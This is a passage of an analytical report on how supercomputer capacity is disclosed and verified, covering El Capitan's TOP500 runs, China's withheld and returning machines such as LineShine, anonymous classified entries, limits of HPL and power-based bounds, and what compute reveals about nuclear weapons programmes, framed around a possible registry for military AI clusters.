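Two facts suggest otherwise. Livermore submitted a new HPCG result for the June 2025 TOP500 list, and it would probably have submitted a better HPL score too if it already had one. The later run also used more chips than the whole machine had in November 2024, when the laboratory announced a peak of 2.79 exaflops, which matches 44,544 chips. By the time of its November 2025 awards, Livermore described a machine with over 46,000 chips and a peak of 2.88 exaflops. It seems to have enlarged El Capitan by about 3% in that year, perhaps by adding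 racks that it had used for testing. It could have done so before March, but the lack of a new HPL score on the June list makes that less likely.

It therefore seems more likely than not that Livermore ran the benchmark after the move, on the classified network. The laboratory could in theory have brought the machine back to the open network for the run. But El Capitan, unlike Red Storm, has storage built in close to its compute nodes, and if anything like the old rule on disks still applies, Livermore would have had to remove or replace that storage first, which is a lot of work for a 4% gain.

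Running the benchmark inside the secure facility would not have put weapons data at risk, since HPL uses none and only a handful of results have to leave the network. But in 2024 a visitor without a clearance could, at least in principle, have watched the result appear beside an operator. For a run inside the secure facility, outsiders would have to rely on the laboratory's account and check whether it is plausible. The 2025 score is clearly plausible, since it is so close to the 2024 score per chip.

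### What happens after the measurement

A registry of military AI clusters could follow the order of events at Livermore. The owner would assemble the cluster, run an agreed benchmark for an hour or two while inspectors watched and counted chips, and only then connect it to a classified network. Inspectors would not need to return to confirm that first figure. No foreign inspector attended El Capitan's run, so foreign inspection is untested, and a military owner might object to visitors in the building even before the computer held classified data.

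TOP500 doesn't make owners repeat the benchmark, so a score can become outdated. HPE's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* still gives the November 2025 score for the June 2026 list. That score would be the same whether El Capitan had spent the intervening months running warhead simulations around the clock or standing idle. It would also be the same if Livermore had added another thousand chips without reporting them.

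El Capitan grew only 3% in 2025, and Livermore published the figures that show it. ASCI Red grew much more when new processors raised its rating from 1.6 to 3.1 teraflops, which helped it hold first place from June 1997 to June 2000. An inspector who had seen only the original machine would have underestimated its later capacity by about half.

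## China's national supercomputers on and off the public list

The United States acknowledges that El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons, but China has made no such declaration about the supercomputers at its national centres. *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the centres' international work as earthquake simulation, weather forecasting and environmental protection. The US government alleges that some of the machines also run nuclear weapons simulations, but it has not published its evidence.

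### What the US government alleges

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added four Chinese organisations to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export controls. They were the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), explains that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

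The bureau did not have to prove this. The committee of officials responsible can add an organisation by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The licensing terms were fairly mild. Officials would consider exports to the four Chinese organisations case by case, but would normally refuse exports to the seven others in the same notice, which the bureau tied to the Haqqani network, a terrorist organisation.

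In June 2019, the second notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), added Sugon, a supercomputer manufacturer, and three chip companies in which Sugon had a stake. It also added the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which the bureau said was owned by a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff. NUDT was already on the list, but the bureau had found it buying goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, and from four other addresses, and added these to its entry. NUDT's licence applications now faced a presumption of denial too. The bureau described the suspected workload a little more precisely than in 2015, as "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities".

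In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven more organisations: the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, among them Sunway Microelectronics and Tianjin Phytium. The bureau gave the same reason for all seven, that they had bought American goods for activities that support China's military, its military modernisation "and/or its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether officials linked any one of the seven to nuclear weapons.

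None of the three notices names the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads and is the nearest Chinese equivalent of Livermore. The Chinese machines that have led the TOP500 stood at national centres in Tianjin, Guangzhou, Wuxi and Shenzhen, not at the academy, so none was a weapons laboratory's own computer, as El Capitan is. If the US government is right about Tianhe-2, weapons scientists shared it with many civilian users, and its published speed would only be an upper limit on the computing power it gave the weapons scientists.

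### First places and missing machines

Until 2017, China readily submitted its best machines to the TOP500. Tianhe-1A took first place in November 2010 and Tianhe-2 in June 2013. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, took it in June 2016 and held it for two years. These were the only three Chinese machines to lead the list in this period, though Xinhua counts four. Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who co-founded the list, recalled that countries treated a place in the top ten as a "trophy", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

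China remained enthusiastic about the public list after the sanctions of February 2015. Tianhe-2 stayed first in both editions that year, and China submitted TaihuLight 16 months after the sanctions. TaihuLight used Chinese-designed processors, whereas Tianhe-2 ran on Intel chips.

China's next two flagship supercomputers never appeared on the public list. *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) estimates that OceanLight reached 1.22 exaflops on HPL and was running by March 2021. It puts an early version of Tianhe-3, which NUDT built, at 1.3 exaflops in October 2021, and the finished machine at perhaps 1.57 exaflops in December 2023. Japan's Fugaku led the public list in 2021, at 0.442 exaflops. If Morgan's figures are right, China had the fastest computer in the world for more than a year before the American machine Frontier became the first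 listed system to pass an exaflop, in 2022.

Morgan's figures come from leaks and from scientists' papers about programs they had run on the machines. Some of the papers were written for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for large scientific computations. The Next Platform, the trade publication he co-founded, first heard about the benchmark results from a contact at a Chinese facility. Dongarra received no results for the ranking, although he told Chik, in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, that "we know they exist". The machines' locations are also uncertain. Morgan places OceanLight in Qingdao and Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, drawing on Chinese state media reports from 2018, attributes the prototypes to the centres in Wuxi and Tianjin. Both accounts could be correct, since a prototype and a finished machine may be in different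 cities, but outsiders cannot confirm this from a list.

### When the submissions stopped

Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit their results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. In the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, a Chinese scientist similarly said that the supply of data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" because of the worsening relationship with the United States. He asked not to be named because he had no authority to speak. Neither account identifies who gave the order or when.

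Published dates for the halt run from 2017 to 2023 because the sources are counting different things:

- insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017. This is the last year in which a Chinese machine led both editions, but Chinese companies went on submitting machines for years afterwards.
- Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives "around 2021" and refers only to the fastest systems. That fits OceanLight, the first flagship that China is known to have finished and withheld.
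- Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023, when China stopped submitting systems of any kind.

Submissions by Lenovo, the computer manufacturer, probably explain the gap between 2021 and 2023. ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine* describes LineShine as the first Chinese submission in a long time that did not come from Lenovo. The company seems to have kept entering machines after the national centres had stopped, so a count of all Chinese entries would have shown no halt until Lenovo stopped too.

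The number of Chinese machines on the list then fell quickly. The counts below come from Tom's Hardware for 2017, DIGITIMES and insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024) for 2023 and the first half of 2024, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) for 2026.

| Edition | Chinese machines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 202 | Tom's Hardware |
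| June 2023 | 134 | DIGITIMES |
| November 2023 | 104 | insideHPC |
| June 2024 | 80 | insideHPC |
| November 2024 | 63 | TOP500 |
| June 2025 | 46 | TOP500 |
| November 2026 | 18 | Xinhua |

China can lose places on the TOP500 without switching off any computers, because a machine drops off the list once 500 faster ones are on it. The threshold keeps rising, and by June 2026 it was 2.66 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). A country that submits nothing new will gradually lose its places, however many machines it builds. China reported no new machines in either 2024 edition or in June 2025.

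A Chinese computing society publishes a separate list of China's supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* found that 21 of its top 50 machines dated from 2021 to 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* gives the top machine's speed as 488 petaflops, which would have placed it eighth on the June 2026 TOP500. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are missing from the Chinese list as well. So Chinese owners could report large machines to a domestic body, at least without much detail, but not the largest ones.

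### LineShine

The National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen unveiled LineShine on 27 April 2026 (Xin, 2026, *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*). Eight weeks later it entered the TOP500 in first place, which it still holds. It achieved 2.198 exaflops, 80% of its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops, while drawing 42.2 megawatts.

The machine contains no American processors. It runs on the LX2, a 304-core chip designed in China, and uses a Chinese network and operating system. The design does depend on one foreign company, the British firm Arm, which licensed the instruction set that the LX2 uses. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, concluded that by barring Chinese centres from American chips, the US government had pushed China to develop a supply chain that is in many ways as good as anyone's.

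Outsiders know more about LineShine than about most Chinese computers, largely because Dongarra visited it and wrote about it. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, says that hardware work began in 2023 and that the HPL problem had 37,647,359 equations. That size implies that the run took about four and a half hours, nearly three times as long as El Capitan's, and needed at least 11.3 petabytes of memory, which is consistent with the roughly 13 petabytes Dongarra reports. The TOP500 core count also works out to exactly 22,680 nodes of two chips each, the number in Dongarra's comparison table. These checks would catch a careless fabrication but can't rule out deception.

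Dongarra also describes what scientists have computed on LineShine:

- a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice at a resolution of one kilometre
- a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds, which took 22.6 hours
- a simulation of a brain with 86 billion neurons
- the airflow around a complete aircraft

The drug search used 20,480 nodes, or 90% of the machine, so LineShine had little capacity for other work that day. But such programs account for only part of the machine's time, and nobody has published how the rest is divided. In 2021 the bureau put the Shenzhen centre on the Entity List on suspicion of supporting the military, and a list of civilian applications doesn't settle whether that suspicion is correct.

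According to Dongarra's report, the designers do not state the chip's exact model, its manufacturer or the process used to make it. Morgan believes that the centre designed the LX2 with Huawei. Tom's Hardware considers the Chinese chipmaker SMIC the obvious candidate to have made it, but only by elimination. The Shenzhen centre publicises some of its programs but withholds the names of companies that the United States could still punish, whereas Livermore names its suppliers and withholds its programs.

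### Why China went silent, and why it came back

According to insideHPC, the consensus theory is that China stopped submitting results because it feared more sanctions. This fits the commercial machines well. Tom's Hardware reports that most systems on China's own Top 100 ran on American technology, so sanctions could have cut off their owners' supplies. DIGITIMES also points out that entries fell after June 2023, and that the US government had blacklisted Inspur, a major Chinese supercomputer manufacturer, that March.

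Fear of sanctions explains the national centres' silence less convincingly. Seven of them were on the Entity List by April 2021. Licences were already hard to get, so they had little left to lose by publishing, yet they stayed silent for another five years. They may have been protecting suppliers not yet on the list, or obeying a general order that took no account of each centre's position.

Tom's Hardware explains the return by noting that LineShine is an all-Chinese design, so the US government cannot cut off its parts. This may have reassured the designers, but it cannot fully explain the return, because OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also ran on Chinese-designed processors and China withheld both. By Morgan's estimates, OceanLight would have ranked fifth and Tianhe-3 third in June 2026. Both were still missing that November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system.

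Prestige was clearly a motive for listing LineShine in 2026. "What I'm surprised by is that they submitted it and want recognition for it," the supercomputing analyst Addison Snell told Reuters. Chinese scientists also used the machine for 14 submissions connected with the Gordon Bell Prize. State media presented the result as proof that sanctions had failed, and People's Daily Online's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) repeated the claim in November. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls were useless, and hoped people would overlook details such as the machine's lack of advanced AI chips.

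China could have gained more prestige by listing OceanLight in 2021 than it did by listing LineShine. OceanLight's estimated speed was nearly three times that of the fastest listed machine at the time, while LineShine beat El Capitan by about a fifth. China presumably wanted recognition both times, so something else must have changed.

World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* reports that Dongarra was given a more specific explanation in China, namely that the designers had built LineShine without government funding and so felt free to submit it. This would explain why one machine returned and the others did not. It would also imply that the ban covers state-funded computers and is still in force, which fits the continued fall in China's entries, to 18.

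The story rests on what interested parties told one visitor, and LineShine doesn't look like a private project. It is housed in a national centre, and its chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Perhaps "without government funding" means without money from the central government's exascale programme. Whatever the exact rule, the designers most likely obtained an exception. One machine in three years, from a country that had 202 on the list in 2017, is weak evidence of a new policy, although Tom's Hardware calls the submission "a deliberate change of posture".

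### Did the ranking bring on the sanctions?

Chinese institutions may have feared that publishing would lead to sanctions, even if publishing did not cause them. If high rankings had provoked the US government, sanctions would probably have followed soon after. The US added the Tianjin centre to the Entity List more than four years after Tianhe-1A took first place, and the Wuxi centre almost five years after TaihuLight first did. The shortest gap was about 20 months, for Tianhe-2.

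The notices cite purchases of American goods, military ownership and military customers, and none mentions the TOP500. In the 2019 notice, the bureau did use a company's own disclosure against it, writing that Sugon "has publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users". But Sugon had disclosed who used its computers, which is much closer to workload than to capacity. The bureau also identified Sugon, Wuxi Jiangnan and NUDT as the leaders of China's exascale effort, so officials did care about speed. They could have learned of that effort without benchmark results, because Chinese state media had already reported on the exascale prototypes.

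Keeping OceanLight's benchmark results off the public list did not keep the Wuxi centre or two Chinese companies off the US Entity List. The Next Platform dates the exascale results to March 2021. In April, the US Bureau of Industry and Security listed the centre along with Sunway Microelectronics, whose name links it to OceanLight's Sunway processors, and Phytium, which designed processors for Tianhe-3.

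Publishing benchmark scores probably did little to cause the sanctions. The notices state legal grounds, though the officials may have had other motives, and leading a famous ranking surely draws attention in Washington. TOP500 entries also name the processor, so Tianhe-2's entry showed that the machine used Intel chips, and the 2015 notice depended on that kind of fact. But the US government hardly needed a ranking to find out what Intel had sold to China. Chinese officials seem to have believed that publishing scores helped cause the sanctions, and that belief, even if mistaken, is enough to keep China from submitting.

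LineShine can't settle the question, because its owners had already been sanctioned. The Shenzhen centre's 2021 entry lists "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", the name of LineShine's builder, as an alias. Any export to either of them that falls under US controls needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal.

The US reaction to LineShine has come mostly from analysts. Techstrong IT's *China Defies U.S. Sanctions to Reclaim Supercomputing Crown With CPU-Only LineShine* reports calls in Washington for tighter export restrictions, but the only person it names as making them is Goodrich, who wants controls on the export and manufacture of ordinary processors for the Chinese market. It also describes the Genesis Mission, which promotes AI and supercomputing for science, and an executive order on quantum computing as government pushback. Neither can be a reply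 to the ranking, because the administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and President Trump signed the quantum order the day before the June list came out.

A new American measure would most likely target the companies that made LineShine's chips, but the US government would first have to identify them. This is a problem for a registry of AI clusters, which would ask owners for the type and number of their chips. A Chinese entry could reveal American chips that had reached the country despite export controls, or a Chinese manufacturer not yet on the Entity List. The United States can publish El Capitan's chip model with almost no risk because no rival can cut off AMD's supplies to Livermore. China would be giving the same kind of information to the government that imposes the sanctions, so it would probably want a promise that nobody would use the registry to enforce export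 controls.

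## Computers the list omits, and what its figures can prove

The United States also has classified computers outside its weapons laboratories. In the late 1990s some of them ranked near the top of the TOP500, usually with their owner listed only as "Government". The last such machine seems to have left the list in 2015.

### Classified machines without a named owner

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, appeared on the list by name. TOP500's *National Security Agency* page lists seven machines installed from 1993 to 1996, all in the segment "Classified", with a speed for each but no city. The highest-ranked was fourth in June 1993. The last one remaining on the list ranked 491st in June 1998 and then dropped off.

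The NSA probably didn't supply these figures. TOP500's *National Security Agency, Fort Meade, Maryland* (1996), a profile by the list's compilers, says that detailed information about the agency's computers was "not directly available". The compilers believed that the agency had the largest Cray T3D ever built, with 1,024 processors. They based this on results from a different benchmark, run on a T3D of that size before it went to a "classified" site. They added that their count of the agency's machines might be wrong.

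That T3D isn't on the NSA's page today. Parallel.ru's *Top500* (1998), a Russian site's copy of the June 1998 edition, lists a 1,024-processor T3D in 42nd place, with a score of 100.5 gigaflops (billions of operations per second) and "Government" as its owner. This is almost certainly the same machine. The compilers credited the NSA with 156.471 gigaflops in 1996, and the T3D's score plus those of six of the seven machines on the NSA's page comes to 156.6. Nearly two-thirds of the computing power they attributed to the agency is now listed under "Government" instead.

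The June 1998 edition gave the owner of the second and third fastest computers as "Government". The top 140 included nine such machines, which together scored 2.23 teraflops, while ASCI Red, in first place, scored 1.34. Two years later, Daukantas (2000), in *Energy holds supercomputing high ground*, counted 75 federal machines on the list. Of these, 22 were classified and had no agency named, including two in the top ten. By November 2000 the number of classified machines had fallen to 17, according to Route Fifty's *U.S. government has world's six fastest computers* (2000).

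ASCI Red also did classified work, but its entry gave Sandia's name and city and listed its use as "Research". The weapons laboratories were unusually open compared with the government's other secret computing operations.

Anonymous entries continued for another 15 years, but none ranked near the top again. The table lists owners' names as they appear in TOP500.

| Owner as listed | Machines | Installed | On the list | Best rank | Fastest score |
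|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | 7 | 1993–1996 | June 1993 – June 1998 | 4 | 30.4 gigaflops |
| Government Classified | 7 | 2005–2011 | November 2005 – June 2012 | 81 | 67.1 teraflops |
| Classified | 1 | 2010 | November 2010 – June 2011 | 244 | 41.3 teraflops |
| Government | 1 | 2013 | June 2013 – June 2015 | 187 | 182.5 teraflops |

The second row comes from TOP500's *Government Classified*, the third from the TOP500 entry for a site with no other name, and the fourth from TOP500's *Government*. All three disclose capacity in some detail, giving processor models and core counts, but omit the owner, location and workload.

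When the list doesn't name a machine's owner, readers can't count the machines reliably. According to its TOP500 entry, a "Government" Cray T3E with 1,084 processors ranked second in November 1998 and was still tenth in November 2000. TOP500 lists another "Government" T3E, with 1,900 processors of the same type, as installed in 2001, and it stayed on the list until June 2005, when it ranked 500th. The second machine may be the first one with more processors added, or it may have belonged to a different agency. The November 2007 list includes a "Government Classified" cluster that is missing from TOP500's page for the site of that name. Two agencies may have shared the label.

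Some of the scores may not come from the machines listed. For models without a result, TOP500 used to estimate one from machines of other sizes, or use the figure for the next smaller system. In June 1998 an anonymous T3E and the US Army's T3E, each with 256 processors, had identical speeds and problem sizes, so one measurement apparently served for both. The anonymous owner had therefore disclosed little more than a model and a processor count, perhaps through the manufacturer, and the list's compilers could fill in the score.

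The anonymous entries probably ended without any decision to withdraw them. Each group's last machine ranked between 423rd and 491st in its final edition, so faster computers would soon have pushed it off the list, and nobody seems to have entered a successor. The loss of these entries still matters for the comparison with AI, because a defence ministry's AI cluster may have more in common with the intelligence agency computers once listed anonymously than with El Capitan.

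### Why absence from the list means little

A reader of the list alone could not tell China's unsubmitted machines from those of the University of Illinois centre, an open academic facility that also does not submit its scores.

Commercial AI computers are now the largest gap in the list. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have built huge ones, but most do not compete for a place, Reuters reported in June 2026. Microsoft's Eagle is an exception. Goodrich, the technology policy specialist, told Reuters that if these companies submitted their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". Reuters also cited a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, which found that xAI's Colossus cluster was already likely more powerful than El Capitan.

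Goodrich gave no figures, and the ranking would depend on the benchmark, since AI chips are designed mainly for arithmetic at lower precision than HPL allows. Even if his ranking is off by a few places, the list leaves out several of the world's largest computers.

Fewer new machines are also appearing on the list. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, which TOP500 called the lowest number recorded "by a wide margin". The Next Platform had counted 45 a year earlier, and considered that edition weak. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low number to AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware. Anyone using the TOP500 to measure the growth of computing would have found near stagnation during a building boom. The list therefore couldn't serve even as a first draft of an inventory for an AI agreement.

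### How TOP500 checks a score

The most rigorous check on an HPL score is built into the benchmark. HPL solves the equations A*x* = *b*, where A is the matrix of coefficients, *b* is the list of right-hand sides and *x* is the solution. It then puts the solution back into the equations and calculates how far off it is:

‖A*x* − *b*‖ ÷ (ε × (‖A‖ × ‖*x*‖ + ‖*b*‖) × *n*)

The double bars denote the size of a matrix or a list of numbers, ε is the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic (2^−53, or about 10^−16), and *n* is the number of equations. The division allows for the error that a correct program would make on a problem of that size, so a good result is small. A run normally passes HPL's check if the result is below 16. *HPL rules and validation*, SCC23 Benchmarking's guide for a student competition, shows a run that scored 0.002 and was marked "PASSED".

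Checking the solution takes about 2*n*² operations, compared with about (2/3)*n*³ to find it. For El Capitan's run, checking takes about one eight-millionth as many operations. The solution is a list of 24.8 million numbers, which would fit in a 200-megabyte file and contain no information about weapons. In principle, an outsider could regenerate the coefficients with the same random number generator and check the solution on an ordinary server.

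A correct answer, however, doesn't show how long the machine took to find it or what method it used. The forbidden shortcut of refining a low-precision result gives an equally accurate answer, so the check can't detect it. On El Capitan the shortcut would greatly raise the score, since the machine's HPL-MxP score is about nine times its HPL score. TOP500 has to rely on the submitter for the running time and the method, or follow up with the site. It acknowledges that "errors are bound to exist" in the Linpack results, in answers to common questions reprinted in R&D World's *TOP500 Answers the Most Frequently Asked Questions* (2015).

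In May 2013 Dongarra, one of the list's organisers, attended a conference in Changsha held by NUDT, the builder of Tianhe-2, and received the results of a benchmark run. *Tianhe-2 supercomputer at 31 petaflops is title contender* (Owano, 2013) reports that the run used 14,336 nodes, with 50 gigabytes of memory on each, and reached 30.65 petaflops in a little over five hours. These figures are consistent, since a matrix that fills that much memory represents about 9.5 million equations, and solving them at that speed takes about 5.1 hours. But Dongarra apparently received the numbers instead of timing the run himself, and fabricated numbers could have been made consistent too.

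TOP500's rules on electrical power are stricter because submitters have gained from reporting low power. The companion Green500 list ranks supercomputers by operations per second per watt. Scogland, Azose and colleagues explain in *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* that a machine's power draw falls towards the end of an HPL run, as the part of the matrix still to be solved shrinks. The early rules allowed a site to measure power over as little as a fifth of the middle 80% of the run. The team behind TSUBAME-KFC, a cluster on the November 2013 list, cut its reported power by 10.9% by picking the best interval. Another cluster, L-CSC, could have improved its efficiency score by 23.9% in the same way.

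The organisers responded by requiring submitters, in TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, to average the power over the whole core of the run. Submitters who can't measure the network that links the processors have to estimate its power from the maximum in the manufacturers' specifications. At the lowest of the three quality levels, a site may still meter only 40 kilowatts' worth of processors and scale up. On a machine of El Capitan's size, that is less than a seven-hundredth of the total. Many sites did not measure power at all, at least in the early years. Scogland and colleagues found that 233 of the 267 power figures on the November 2014 Green500 were derived from other numbers.

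### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A treaty that limited computing capacity would give owners a reason to understate it, just as the Green500 gives them a reason to understate power use. The TOP500 ranks machines by speed, so its rules on speed guard against inflated results. It disqualifies systems whose main purpose is a high ranking and those assembled only to run Linpack. It also limits the machines at a manufacturer's own sites to 5% of the manufacturer's total installed performance. None of its published rules stops an owner from submitting a score that is too low.

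An HPL score from an honest run therefore gives a lower bound on a machine's capacity. The machine may be capable of more if the owner left out some of the processors or tuned the program badly. The Tianhe-2 run in Changsha used only about 90% of the machine. Scores also tend to rise when owners rerun the benchmark. In November 2025, El Capitan's score rose by 4%, and a new measurement of JUPITER reached 1.000 exaflops, making it the fourth listed machine to reach an exaflop, according to TOP500.

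An inspector checking whether a state has kept below a computing limit has to show that the state's machine can't exceed it, and a slow benchmark run doesn't show that.

An owner could easily understate a computer's score. Early editions of the TOP500 also published the problem size at which each machine reached half of its best speed. In June 1998, ASCI Red needed 235,000 equations to reach its best speed and 63,000 to reach half of it. By choosing the smaller problem, Sandia could have submitted 0.67 teraflops instead of 1.34 after a run of about four minutes. The program would still have printed "PASSED" because the answer would have been correct. SCC23 Benchmarking notes that HPL has no minimum running time. An owner could also slow down the chips or switch some of them off.

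The weapons laboratories have never had a reason to understate their computing capacity, and they have had a reason to advertise it. When NNSA head Jill Hruby opened the new power and cooling plant for Livermore's computers in 2022, she called it "a visible sign to the rest of the world" of the agency's capability and its intent to lead in supercomputing, which she said contributed to deterrence, according to LLNL. A government that wants others to know how strong it is will publish high and probably honest figures, but those figures are weak evidence of what it would report under a limit on computing.

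The theoretical peak, Rpeak, can understate the computing capacity that an inspector needs to bound, although TOP500's published answers describe it as "an upper bound on performance". El Capitan's Rpeak is 2.821 exaflops. TOP500 calculates Rpeak from each processor's advertised clock rate, but some processors can run faster, according to a note on the list. More seriously, Rpeak covers only the chips that the owner reports. Inspectors could correct this for a known machine by counting its chips, but their count would not cover a second machine nearby.

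### What Livermore's power supply could feed

Every operation takes energy, so a building's power supply limits the computing inside it, whatever chips the owner lists. Livermore's supply is public. Before El Capitan arrived, the laboratory raised it from 45 to 85 megawatts by adding transmission lines, switches and substations (NNSA 2022). *The Road to El Capitan*, a laboratory booklet by Auten and Epperly, includes an aerial photograph of the electrical yard and cooling towers.

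El Capitan's efficiency is also public. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* gives it as 60.94 gigaflops per watt on HPL. If all 85 megawatts went to computers of that kind, they could reach

85,000,000 watts × 60.94 gigaflops per watt ≈ 5.2 exaflops,

which is almost three times the 1.8 exaflops that Livermore has published for El Capitan.

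This calculation makes several assumptions, the first being that no power goes to cooling or to losses in the building. *Cooling exascale*, from the data centre trade publication DCD, reports that the computing building used 1.1 to 1.2 watts for every watt that reached its computers, and that the laboratory was aiming for 1.02 with its exascale machines. It is unclear whether the 85 megawatts has to cover that overhead. The cooling plant sets a looser limit, since its 28,000 tons of capacity can remove about 98 megawatts of heat.

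Another assumption is that the computers all match El Capitan's efficiency. The table shows how the ceiling moves when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Ceiling (exaflops) |
|---|---|
| All 85 megawatts reach computers as efficient as El Capitan | 5.2 |
| Overhead of 1.02, the laboratory's target | 5.1 |
| Overhead of 1.2, the high end for the older building | 4.3 |
| No overhead, with LineShine's efficiency of 52.07 gigaflops per watt | 4.4 |
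| No overhead, with chips twice as efficient as El Capitan's | 10.4 |

Power figures for the same machine also vary. Dongarra puts El Capitan's draw at 36 megawatts in his comparison of leading machines, while the TOP500 lists 29.7. The higher figure implies lower efficiency and reduces the ceiling to about 4.3 exaflops. If it overstates the machine's power draw, an inspector who relied on it would set the ceiling too low.

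The last row of the table matters most for a treaty. "At most 5.2 exaflops" holds only if the chips are no more efficient than El Capitan's, and a state could replace its chips without changing the power supply. An inspector would have to assume the most efficient chips the state could plausibly obtain, and recalculate the limit whenever better ones appeared. For an AI cluster, the calculation would also need a measure of efficiency at lower precision, where chips perform many more operations per watt.

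Suppose a treaty limited each site to 2 exaflops of 64-bit computing. Livermore's published score would suggest that it complied, but its power supply could support about two and a half times the limit. Both figures are correct, but neither would establish whether the site complied. El Capitan's Rpeak is already over the limit, so the parties would first have to agree on which speed counts.

Hruby said at the opening that the laboratory wanted the spare power so it could install a second exascale machine without first switching off El Capitan. A 2017 plan cited by DCD put that machine in 2028. Other computers also share the supply. Most large computing sites probably have spare capacity for similar reasons, so an upper limit inferred from the power supply will usually be well above what the owner has installed. Measuring electricity use would narrow the gap but would miss idle machines.

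All of this also depends on knowing which building houses the computer. From 2013 to 2015, TOP500 listed a 182-teraflop cluster with "Government" as its owner and no city, so an outsider had a lower bound on computing capacity but didn't know which substation to look at.

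## What computing power reveals about a nuclear weapons programme

China's LineShine is faster than El Capitan, but that doesn't show that Chinese scientists can simulate a warhead better than Livermore can. A useful simulation also requires the right software, data from past nuclear tests to check it against, and people who can judge the result. A computer's published speed gives no information about these. The speed does indicate roughly how detailed a country's simulations could be and how many it could run, and the US government has several reasons for wanting others to know that.

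### Material, test data, codes and designers

To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium before it needs a computer. The amount required is small. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists a statement, declassified in 1994, that 4 kilograms of plutonium would hypothetically be enough for one nuclear explosive device. But making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from the spent fuel, and enriching uranium takes an enrichment plant. These facilities are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide.

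Anything beyond a basic design also depends on test data. The older American weapons codes (the programs that simulate a warhead) left out much of the physics and simplified the shape of the weapon, so designers tuned adjustable numbers in them until the results matched a real explosion. A faster computer would run a badly tuned code more quickly, but with the same errors. Newer codes calculate more of the physics directly, but the laboratories still have to check them against old tests, and failed tests are especially useful. In 1999 researchers at Livermore used a three-dimensional simulation to explain why a test had failed more than 20 years earlier.

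The United States has an unusually large store of nuclear test data. It carried out 1,054 tests before it stopped, according to C4ISRNET's *How US nuclear testing moratorium launched a supercomputing revolution* (2022). Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* adds that the Cold War programme produced about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types and employed more than 100,000 skilled workers. Much of what those workers knew is hard to write down. *The Artisanal Nuke*, an Air University study, calls the present work an "artisanal preservation effort", unlike the massive industry most people imagine.

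China has carried out far fewer tests. In the late 1990s the US Department of Energy judged that, under a test ban, China would need powerful computers for its nuclear weapons more than any other country would. So a very fast computer in a weapons programme could indicate either strength or a need to make up for a shortage of test data.

### What older warheads were designed on

Designing a nuclear weapon does not take enormous computing power and never did, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study of American export controls on supercomputers. The study notes that the designers of the first nuclear weapons used mechanical calculators. At Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945, people employed as "computers", often the wives of scientists or technicians, each did one or two operations, wrote the result on a card and passed it on.

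The export rules of the 1990s measured computers in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Goodman and colleagues judged that a state could design first-generation weapons on a machine below 1,500 Mtops. They thought later generations would require at least 1,500 Mtops as well as nuclear tests, and that no computer then available was likely to be enough without test data.

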